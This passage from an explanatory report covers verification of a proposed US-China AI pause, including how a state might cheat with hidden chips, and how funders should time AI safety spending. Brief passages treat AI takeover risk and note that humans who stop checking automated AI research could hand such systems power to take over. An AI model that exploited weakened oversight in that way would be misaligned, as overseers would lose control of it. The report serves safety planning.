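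Plan A differs from the example in a way that matters more than these adjustments, because both countries raise their limits together and neither has much of a lead by 2035. Gan finds that if a cheat needs as much progress as a developer makes in 12 months at full speed to gain a decisive advantage, cooperation between equal rivals lasts only until month 12.4. If six months' worth is enough, cooperation never begins. Enforcing a tie may persuade China to sign, but it removes the safety margin that a lead provides.

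Gan's cheat, however, secretly runs a full research programme with computing power that grows throughout the pause. Under Plan A, a cheat would have only the chips that inspectors had missed. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so somebody with 1.5 per cent of the chips works about 12 per cent as fast. If the hidden stock did not grow, 12 months' worth of progress would take nearly 12 years, close to the AI Futures Project's own estimate of more than a decade. It would take about eight years if the cheat used every hidden chip for research. But if 10 per cent of the chips were hidden, the nearly 12 years would fall to about four and a half, which is shorter than the pause. Plan A therefore depends heavily on how many chips inspectors can find and whether any new ones escape them.

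### Cheating by discovery

Counting chips does not stop researchers from finding better ways to build AI. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that somebody may discover how to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that controlling large data centres would then be of little use. The commenter wants governments to restrict what researchers publish and to put Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories.

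The AI Futures Project replies that its plan already includes significant efforts to slow progress in methods. It adds that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI system was safe. Another commenter points out that secrecy would leave such a method known only to the two governments, the parties most able to cheat with it, and each could use it without the other finding out.

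One reader prefers to limit the supply of computing power and let methods improve slowly, and thinks this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Fewer new chips would also slow the clock in Gan's model. But Plan A relies on abundant computing power for its economic benefits, which are part of what would make a slowdown politically acceptable. In a video about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox describe an economy that still roughly doubles every year.

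### A lost lead, or a pause that goes wrong

Critics of a pause also object that the leader would throw away its advantage. President Trump responded to Amodei's essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A leader that pauses alone for too long does lose its lead, but a mutual pause preserves the gap in capability. A lead is also worth less than it appears if the race may end in catastrophe, and how much less depends on the risk. In Gan's example, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, cooperation ends almost at once, because each country gains too little from it to justify monitoring. Governments that think AI is fairly safe therefore have little reason to accept Plan A, and a better inspection system would not change that.

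Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. That would be a negative carry-over, similar to the one Cotton-Barratt worries could follow from predictions that AI is imminent. An exemption for national security could push research into secret military projects. Chips and methods could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A temporary ban could also become permanent, which Bostrom considers a great loss.

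Plan A addresses some of these problems. It covers military projects, and its capability limit rises in stages before 2035, which gives people experience with stronger systems. It also sets a date for ending the pause, although that could mean restarting development before anyone has solved alignment. A rule based on test results, like Bostrom's, avoids both a premature start and an arbitrary end. But governments would have to agree on the tests in advance, and each would be tempted to dispute a result it disliked. The short pauses developers have carried out avoided most of these problems, but none lasted long enough to show whether the problems would arise in a longer pause.

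### Building verification before anyone needs it

Alexander estimates that the technology for monitoring data centres is one to two years from being ready. The leading country is less than a year ahead, so a government that waits for a dangerous model before starting this work would probably use up its lead before it could verify anything. It might then have to choose between pausing alone and trusting a rival to pause too.

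Counting chips takes even longer. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimate that about a quarter of the computing power available to China comes from smuggled chips. Epoch AI's estimate spans a range of over a million H100-equivalents, while 1.5 per cent of China's total is only about 40,000. Chips are hard to trace when their sellers have falsified the sales records, though inspectors could find some of them in large data centres.

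Registering new chips for several years before a pause reduces the share of computing power that is uncounted. Suppose that inspectors never find the uncounted chips but register every new one, and that total computing power doubles each year. The uncounted share then halves each year, falling from 25 per cent to 1.5 in about four years. Plan A allows six years between the deal and the pause. An emergency agreement that began its pause within months would leave a potential cheat with up to a quarter of the chips, enough to gain the same decisive advantage in just under three years.

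Governments can begin without a treaty by registering new chips at the factory, paying for research on monitoring and training inspectors. Amodei's embedded evaluators would give people practice in checking what developers do with their computing power. Most of these measures would also help to enforce export controls and domestic safety rules, so they would keep much of their value if advanced AI comes late or the two countries never agree to pause. Cheaper monitoring is especially valuable, since in Gan's example halving its cost extends cooperation by more than a year.

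Inspection also carries a risk that Gan leaves out. A state that shows its rival where its chips are and what they are running may reveal secrets or give the rival a list of targets for sabotage. This is another reason to start with small exchanges, such as joint tests of monitoring equipment, while neither side has much to lose.

Political agreement is still far off. Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, where they could discuss such tests. Plan A would require them to go much further and, on its schedule, let each other's inspectors into their most valuable data centres by 2029.

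## When funders and researchers should spend on AI safety

The monitoring that a pause would depend on takes years to develop, so somebody has to pay for it long before anyone knows when the pause will come. Charitable funders face this timing problem across AI safety. They can spend now, while few people work on the subject, or invest the money and spend more once they know better what dangerous AI looks like. Researchers face a similar choice between working on today's systems and giving several years to a degree, a book or a new organisation.

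### A 2022 model of the spending rate

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI safety, estimated at about $4 billion. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence, and invests the rest. Research means technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence means a say in how developers build AGI, which can come from personal contacts or from laws.

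With M for money, R for research, I for influence and x for yearly spending on each, their best guesses give

rate of change of M = r·M − x_R − x_I

rate of change of R = x_R^0.3 − 0.03·R

rate of change of I = c·x_I^0.2·I^0.3 − 0.25·I

The growth rate r starts at 20 per cent a year, close to the recent growth of the effective altruism community's money, and falls towards 8.5 per cent, the historical return on shares in large American companies. The factor c shrinks as more people compete to influence developers, until influence costs 50 times what it did in 2015. Influence loses half its value in under three years, while research loses about 3 per cent a year.

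The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 represent diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research spending produces only 23 per cent more research, so a surge is expensive. Leaving aside growth and decay, a funder who spends $100 million a year for ten years gets five times as much research as one who spends $1 billion in a single year. But if AGI arrives at the end of the first year, the funder who spent everything has twice as much research ready as the one who spread the money out.

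Research and influence together make up *preparedness*, and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. The first improvements achieve little, those in the middle achieve a lot, and the last ones add little again. Cook and Corlouer then searched for the spending path with the best average chance of success over all the dates when AGI might arrive. These are the average yearly rates they found for 2022 to 2030, as shares of the funder's capital:

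| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI by 2030 (median) | AGI by 2040 (median) | AGI by 2050 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Researchers concluded that funders should together spend at least 5 per cent of their capital a year on AI safety, and in some cases up to 35 per cent. At the time, funders were spending at most 3 per cent.

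The spending rate is highest when safety is hard and AGI is near, because only a large immediate effort can reach the steep part of the curve. It is lowest when safety is hard but AGI is far off. Money spent early then moves the funder along the flat part, so it does better to let its capital grow until it can fund the whole climb up the curve.

Many of these rates would still have left the funder richer. If capital grows at 20 per cent a year, a funder that spends 12 per cent ends the year with more capital, while one that spends 35 per cent ends with less. The best schedule usually improved the result by only 5 to 15 per cent compared with spending each year's growth, so the exact rate mattered less than avoiding a very low one.

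Cook and Corlouer also tried adding a warning, or "fire alarm", shortly before AGI. If the funder learns the date six months ahead and can spend a tenth of its money in that time, the result improves by 36 per cent. With a year's notice and a fifth of the money, it improves by 56 per cent. In the model, the best rate of spending before the warning goes up, even though a likely warning might seem a reason to save more. This is probably because they expect last-minute work to be more productive when it can build on earlier research and contacts.

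### How far to trust the 35 per cent

The model has about 40 inputs. Cook guessed their values and says he spent "at least five minutes" on each, sometimes no more. In November 2022 he varied nearly all of them at random instead of fixing each at a best guess. The best constant spending rate was then 4 to 6 per cent a year, and the best two-stage plan spent about 8 per cent a year until 2030 and 6 per cent afterwards. The 35 per cent rate therefore suits a funder who is confident both that AGI is near and that safety is hard. A funder who is unsure of either should be much closer to the bottom of the range, though still above what funders were spending in 2022.

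Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness, especially for late dates, is that it leaves out outside research. Universities, companies and governments will do safety research whatever the funder does, and if they do a lot of it, the funder's schedule hardly matters.

A simpler model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, produced lower spending rates. The best rate peaks at about 3 per cent a year if the median date for AGI is around 2050, and is still only 5 per cent if that date is ten years away. An important difference is that money left over after a safe transition still has value in this model, because the funder can use it for other good things. An earlier draft gave leftover money no value and recommended spending a much larger share each decade. Funders who agree about AGI's date can therefore still disagree about the rate if they disagree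 about how useful money will be afterwards.

The 2022 calculation also shows how fragile savings can be. More than half of the $32.3 billion that Cook and Corlouer counted in the effective altruism community was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed within weeks. In their main model, capital grew smoothly, though in the November version it could shrink. Trained researchers are a safer investment in this respect because they keep their skills when a donor goes bankrupt, even if someone else has to pay them.

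### What a better forecast is worth

If the best spending rate depends so much on the date, a funder might pay for better forecasts before deciding. Cook (2022) estimated their value in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*. He compared a short view, with a median date of 2027, and a medium view, with a median of 2039. A funder that went from being nearly certain of the medium view to nearly certain of the short one, and changed its spending to match, would improve its result by about 40 per cent. The opposite change would improve it by about 20 per cent.

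A shift of less than ten percentage points between the two views was worth little or nothing, and even going from 40 to 60 per cent confidence in the short view changed little. A funder near the middle already has a schedule that does reasonably well on either view. This suggests that forecasting work is most valuable to people who are very sure of a date and could be wrong. The worst mistake in the main model was to be confident in an early date when AGI came later and safety was hard, because the funder had already spent money that it should have left to grow.

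In 2022 funders could act without settling the question, because Cook found they were spending too little even on the medium view.

### What funders do now

Spending has since grown rapidly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed as much in August 2026 as in all of 2025.

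Other funders are growing too. The *AI safety funder bulletin* compiles rough figures from public information, and these are its five largest funders for 2026:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |

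Together they go from $525 million to about $1.7 billion. Some money may be counted twice. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient is also a little higher than the foundation's own, which may cover a narrower set of grants.

The share of their capital that funders are spending is harder to estimate, because the capital has grown as well. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the IPO price. Cook and Corlouer assumed that about 15 per cent of the effective altruism community's money was for AI safety. If the same share of the founders' pledge went to AI safety, that would be about $17 billion. Spending 5 per cent of that a year would take $840 million, and spending 35 per cent would take $5.9 billion, on top of what other donors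 give. So funders could triple their giving and still be spending a smaller share of the available money than before.

The expected money is a reason to spend now. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) describes an argument from Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics, that a dollar given to a charity this year is worth more if the charity will receive a great deal of money next year. If research spending triples from one year to the next, the 2022 model's exponent of 0.3 implies that the last dollar spent in the first year buys about twice as much research as the last dollar spent in the second. Coefficient Giving adds that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today prepares them to use the later money well.

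Coefficient combines a surge with steadier work. One team plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams are organised by subject and hedge across different possible arrival dates. The foundation's head of AI and biosecurity grants believes most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI came late. Some grants are meant to last, such as $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. The foundation now also moves quickly, and approved $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation about it.

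Moving quickly also has risks. A foundation that decides in 12 days will probably make more mistakes, and an organisation that triples its staff must pay them every year, even if the expected donations don't arrive. Eisenhower raised the same objection to building up military forces for 1954.

Coefficient's main limit is staff time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which advertises jobs at Coefficient, estimates that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. At those rates, Coefficient would need between 60 and 200 new grantmakers to spend an extra $5.9 billion a year. It has about 70 people working on AI safety, by the funder bulletin's count. It also needs capable people to fund, and they are as hard to find quickly as Project Glasswing's maintainers.

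### How much effort is worth at different dates

Planners need to know both a date's probability and its leverage, which is how much a unit of effort achieves if AI arrives then. In January 2026, Forethought compared leverage for three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research.

If this happens by the end of 2027, the world will look much as it does today. An American company will probably be first, and people who work on AI safety will have close contacts inside it. If it happens by 2035, governments and companies will have had a decade to get used to AI, but today's leading developers may no longer be ahead. If it happens by 2045, China and the United States will be about equally likely to lead, and people who work on AI safety will have had 20 more years to learn.

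Forethought separates two kinds of work. Some of it reduces the risk of AI takeover, and the rest makes the future better if there is no takeover, for example by preventing people from using AI to seize power. Their values are

takeover work = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

other work = improvement in that future × chance of avoiding a takeover

Work to prevent an AI takeover and work to prevent a dictatorship are each worth more when the other is likely to succeed, because there is little point in preventing a takeover if a dictator then rules the world for ever.

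Takeover work can reduce risk more on early dates, because fewer people will have worked on the problem, the risk is probably higher to begin with, and the people who matter are easier to reach. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policy specialists have the most leverage on these dates because they already know the field and can start at once. Funders have more leverage nearer 2035, because more organisations will be able to use large sums by then. Progress after research is automated is also more likely to be slower on later dates, which would give funders time to buy research from AI systems.

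For work on the quality of the future, Forethought tentatively favours dates around 2045. It expects a better chance of avoiding a takeover then, but cannot tell whether improvements become easier or harder.

### Two guesses about the value of the future

The recommendation for takeover work depends partly on how good a future without a takeover would be on each date. Mia and Will, two researchers at Forethought, estimated this separately by multiplying four probabilities: avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, having people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding serious failures in how those people reflect and bargain. A score of 1 would mean that a nearly ideal future is certain.

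| AI research automated by | Mia's estimate | Will's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Mia's scores are three to five times as high as Will's, but only the ratios between dates affect the choice. Both estimate that a future beginning in 2035 would be about 1.3 to 1.5 times as valuable as one beginning in 2027. Leaving aside the odds of each date, a researcher who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point if AI came in 2035 should therefore concentrate on 2027 only if they could cut it by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points if AI came in 2027.

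For 2027, Mia gives the United States an 85 per cent chance of a decisive strategic advantage, with a 22 per cent chance that it then leads to a coup. She gives China a 10 per cent chance of the same advantage, with a 50 per cent chance of extreme concentration of power. That makes the total risk 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24 per cent. She thinks American coups are less likely by 2045, but she puts China's chance at 50 per cent. This judgement about China is the main reason the estimates fall on late dates.

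The advantage of 2035 over 2027 has weaker support. If Mia and Will had used only the first two probabilities, for concentration of power and other catastrophes, 2035 would have been just 4 to 6 per cent better. Nearly all of the difference comes from the last two, about people's values and their ability to reflect, and Mia calls her own numbers for these "illegible guesses". Her 2045 column also seems to contain an error, because its four probabilities multiply to 0.16 instead of 0.14. Correcting it would reduce the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93 per cent to about 75 per cent, without changing the order of the years.

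The researchers put little weight on the numbers and write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 on top. The distinction between the date when effort reduces the most risk and the date when success is worth most is more useful than the percentages. The advice that experienced people prepare for early dates holds even if the estimates are fairly far off, because so few others can do the work in time.

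### Ord's case for broad timelines

Funders and researchers still have to weight leverage by probability, and Ord thinks most people spread their probabilities over too narrow a range of dates. In *Broad Timelines*, his essay for Forethought, he considers AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if misaligned and is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

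Ord argues that experts with different kinds of evidence still disagree about when advanced AI will arrive after hearing each other's reasons, so anyone who settles on a narrow range must assume that nearly all the others are mistaken. Many experts known for a particular date also have wide distributions. Kokotajlo's distribution, as Ord reports it, peaks in 2028 for AI that equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance that such AI would exist by then. He gave a 10 per cent chance that it would arrive within a year and a 10 per cent chance that it would take more than 25 years.

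A single date hides a forecaster's uncertainty from the public. Ord expects people to treat a named year as a deadline and to dismiss the forecaster once it passes, even if the forecaster gave it only a 50% chance. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt worried about the same loss of credibility.

Ord distinguishes *hedging* against AI arriving early from *betting* on it. Hedging means giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. Betting means acting as if AI will come early and neglecting other possible dates. Ord thinks that governments, academics and civil society hedge far too little. He thinks people who already work on AI safety may be betting instead, though he says he cannot see enough of their work to be sure.

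He also lists changes that a late date would bring. By 2035 there may be different leading companies, methods and presidents, and the American chip controls he worries about may have backfired. People preparing for such a world should prefer approaches that do not depend on who is in charge today. They should also be less willing to compromise their values to please today's corporate and government leaders.

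Some valuable projects need many years to produce results. In 2009 Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. He says he stopped himself from writing another book because he feared AI would arrive first. A book takes about five years from first plan to real influence. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI in that time at one in five, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after allowing for that risk.

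His examples are successful projects, and most books and organisations have much less effect than those did. That is a reason to choose carefully among quick projects as well as slow ones.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Forecasts have changed a good deal since Ord wrote. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI was improving at programming faster than they had expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, after adding evidence on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue.

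A much larger change followed in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. All of them now expect a *Superhuman AI Researcher* in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This is AI so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

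Others accept the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz gives a somewhat under 50 per cent chance of such a system in 2027. The newsletter Multiplier uses the views of Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, which imply slightly later dates. Ege Erdil, who co-founded Epoch AI, had a much later median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, according to Ord.

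| Forecaster | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | The same | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | The same | 50% before 2029 |
| Greenblatt, in Multiplier | Full automation of AI research | 25% by September 2028, 50% by March 2031 |
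| Kokotajlo, in Ord | AI equal to top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 |
| Ord | AI able to take over, and doubling the rate of progress | Median 2038 |
| Erdil, in Ord | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

The rows describe different events, so some of the gaps may not be real disagreements. A company could automate its research in 2027 while offices elsewhere took many more years to change, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. A funder who wants to influence how companies automate research should use the first four rows, because the funded work has to be finished before that automation happens.

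In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam disputes much of the evidence for early dates. METR's best-known chart tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, using tests that a computer can score. Naam argues that real work is messier, and that internal figures from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks there. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implies.

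Naam's objection is strong against forecasts that simply extend the chart, but it does not directly address the November forecast, which started from an estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. AI could also speed up a research team by doing many short tasks, even if it cannot yet do long ones alone. More detailed figures from Anthropic would help to settle the matter.

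The forecast by Lifland and colleagues also leaves out any deliberate slowdown, but a funder has to allow for one. Anthropic has already postponed a training run, and governments might act after a serious incident. The chance of an early date is therefore somewhat lower than the forecast alone suggests, and it depends partly on how seriously people take the forecast. Mowshowitz warns against plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans with no fallback if nothing decisive happens that year.

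### How much more slow work must achieve

These differences matter for somebody choosing between quick and slow work. From Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, Ord derives a 28 per cent chance that AI equal to top experts arrives during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029. The chance is 35 per cent for the next term, 13 per cent for the one after and 24 per cent for everything later, which makes 72 per cent for dates after the current term.

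Suppose that quick work is worth 1 whenever AI arrives, while slow work is worth V but only if AI arrives after this term. The two are equal when

0.72 × V = 1, or V ≈ 1.4.

Slow work must therefore achieve about 40 per cent more than quick work to be the better choice. If quick work counts three times as much when AI comes early, because fewer people are working on the problem, the condition becomes

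0.72 × V = 0.28 × 3 + 0.72, or V ≈ 2.2.

Both results assume that quick work keeps its full value if AI arrives late. If it keeps only half, the required V in the second case drops to about 1.7. The table gives the same calculation for other odds.

| Chance that AI arrives this term | Quick work counts the same early | Quick work counts triple early | Triple early, half carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
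| 20% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 28% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 8.0 | 7.5 |

At Ord's odds, which are no higher than those in the first row, much slow work is worth doing, because a new field of research or a good training programme might easily achieve twice as much as a quick project. At 70 per cent, which is closer to the November forecast, slow work must achieve about eight times as much if early effort counts triple. Few projects are likely to achieve that, but someone with no useful skills to offer before 2029 gives up little quick work by choosing slow work.

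The tripling comes from Multiplier, which applies it to a student who could start a two-year master's in public policy in January 2027. The degree would make the student 40 per cent more effective from 2029 to 2036. Multiplier weights each period by the share of important decisions about AI that will fall in it, using Greenblatt's estimates of 15 per cent before 2029 and 45 per cent from 2029 to 2036. On those weights alone, the student loses 15 points by studying and gains 40 per cent of 45, or 18, so the degree is barely worthwhile. If early decisions count triple, the loss rises to 45 points and the degree is no longer worthwhile.

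This degree stops being worthwhile once early effort counts more than 1.2 times as much as later effort. Multiplier took its factor of 3 from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey at Coefficient Giving, and says the factor may be completely wrong. But the true factor would have to be far lower than 3 to make the degree worthwhile. A degree that let the student do useful policy work at the same time would be much easier to defend.

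A funder can prepare for both early and late dates by supporting quick and slow projects, which is harder for an individual. In the 2022 model, returns diminish, so the thousandth quick project achieves much less than the first. On that assumption, a funder should keep paying for the best slow projects even if it thinks early dates are likely. Ord's odds and those of Lifland and colleagues would lead to different proportions of quick and slow work, but a large funder using either would still spend something on slow work.

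### Saving for AI researchers

A funder who expects AI to take over research could instead save money until AI can do safety research. Human researchers are scarce and take years to train. Forethought points out that once AI can do a particular job well, a funder could pay for as many equally skilled copies as it wanted, without recruiting anyone. A dollar might then buy far more research than it does today.

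The same reasoning applies to choosing research questions. If AI will soon multiply how much thinking people can devote to strategy, today's researchers should concentrate on what people must know before then. For example, they need to work out now how to tell whether an AI's safety research is sound, because any plan to rely on that research needs an answer first. They might leave the detailed law of a society that includes superintelligent AI until later.

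Whether saving works depends on how much of the money the funder can use in time. Suppose that AI research will be k times as productive per dollar as human research now, that there is a probability q of a period when people can safely use it, and that the funder can spend only a share f of its savings during that period. Ignoring investment growth and diminishing returns, saving is better when

q·f·k > 1.

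If the period has a 50% chance of happening and the funder can spend a tenth of its savings during it, AI research must be more than 20 times as productive per dollar. If the funder has prepared well enough to spend half its savings, the threshold drops to four times.

Cook and Corlouer guessed that their fire alarm would give about six months' warning, with a range of one month to two years, and that a funder could spend about a tenth of its money in that time. They thought that doubling spending by then would produce only 3.5 per cent more research. They expected a few people inside the leading laboratory to do the last useful work. However, they suggested assuming much better returns if progress is slow enough for people to use highly capable AI tools.

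Checking the work could also use up much of the time. In an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers group, Ajeya Cotra of METR says that people will slow the research down if they check everything the AI systems do, but will give the systems the power to take over if they stop checking. Developers need methods that let them rely on AI research with less checking, and they have to develop most of those methods beforehand.

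A charitable funder may not be able to buy access to the best AI systems for research. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview and OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, and a company with a superhuman AI researcher would have even stronger reasons to keep it for itself. The companies would then decide how much AI labour goes to safety. They say they plan to move AI labour to safety work, but none had committed to a particular share when Rob Wiblin interviewed Cotra in October 2025. Any computing time they used for safety during an intelligence explosion would be taken from the work of staying ahead.

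These objections to saving are strongest if AI automates research in 2027 and progress then accelerates quickly. They matter less if automation comes in the 2030s and progress stays slow enough for people to use human-level AI for several years. Saving money for automated researchers is therefore partly a bet that automation will come later, even though it sounds like preparation for imminent AI. A funder worried about 2027 would do better to pay now for methods of checking AI research, and to secure access to models and computing power before the companies that own them have a reason to refuse.
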